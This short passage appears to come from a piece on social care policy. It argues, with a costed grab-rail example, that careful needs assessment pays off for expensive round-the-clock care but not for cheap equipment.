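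The right amount of context probably depends on what is at stake. Suppose ten people ask a council for a £40 grab rail, and three of them don't need one. Giving all ten a rail costs £400. Assessing each person's home at £300 a visit and providing only seven rails costs £3,280, about eight times as much, and all ten people have to justify their requests. For round-the-clock care, however, a careful assessment costs little compared with the support itself, and a mistake can leave someone without help at night.
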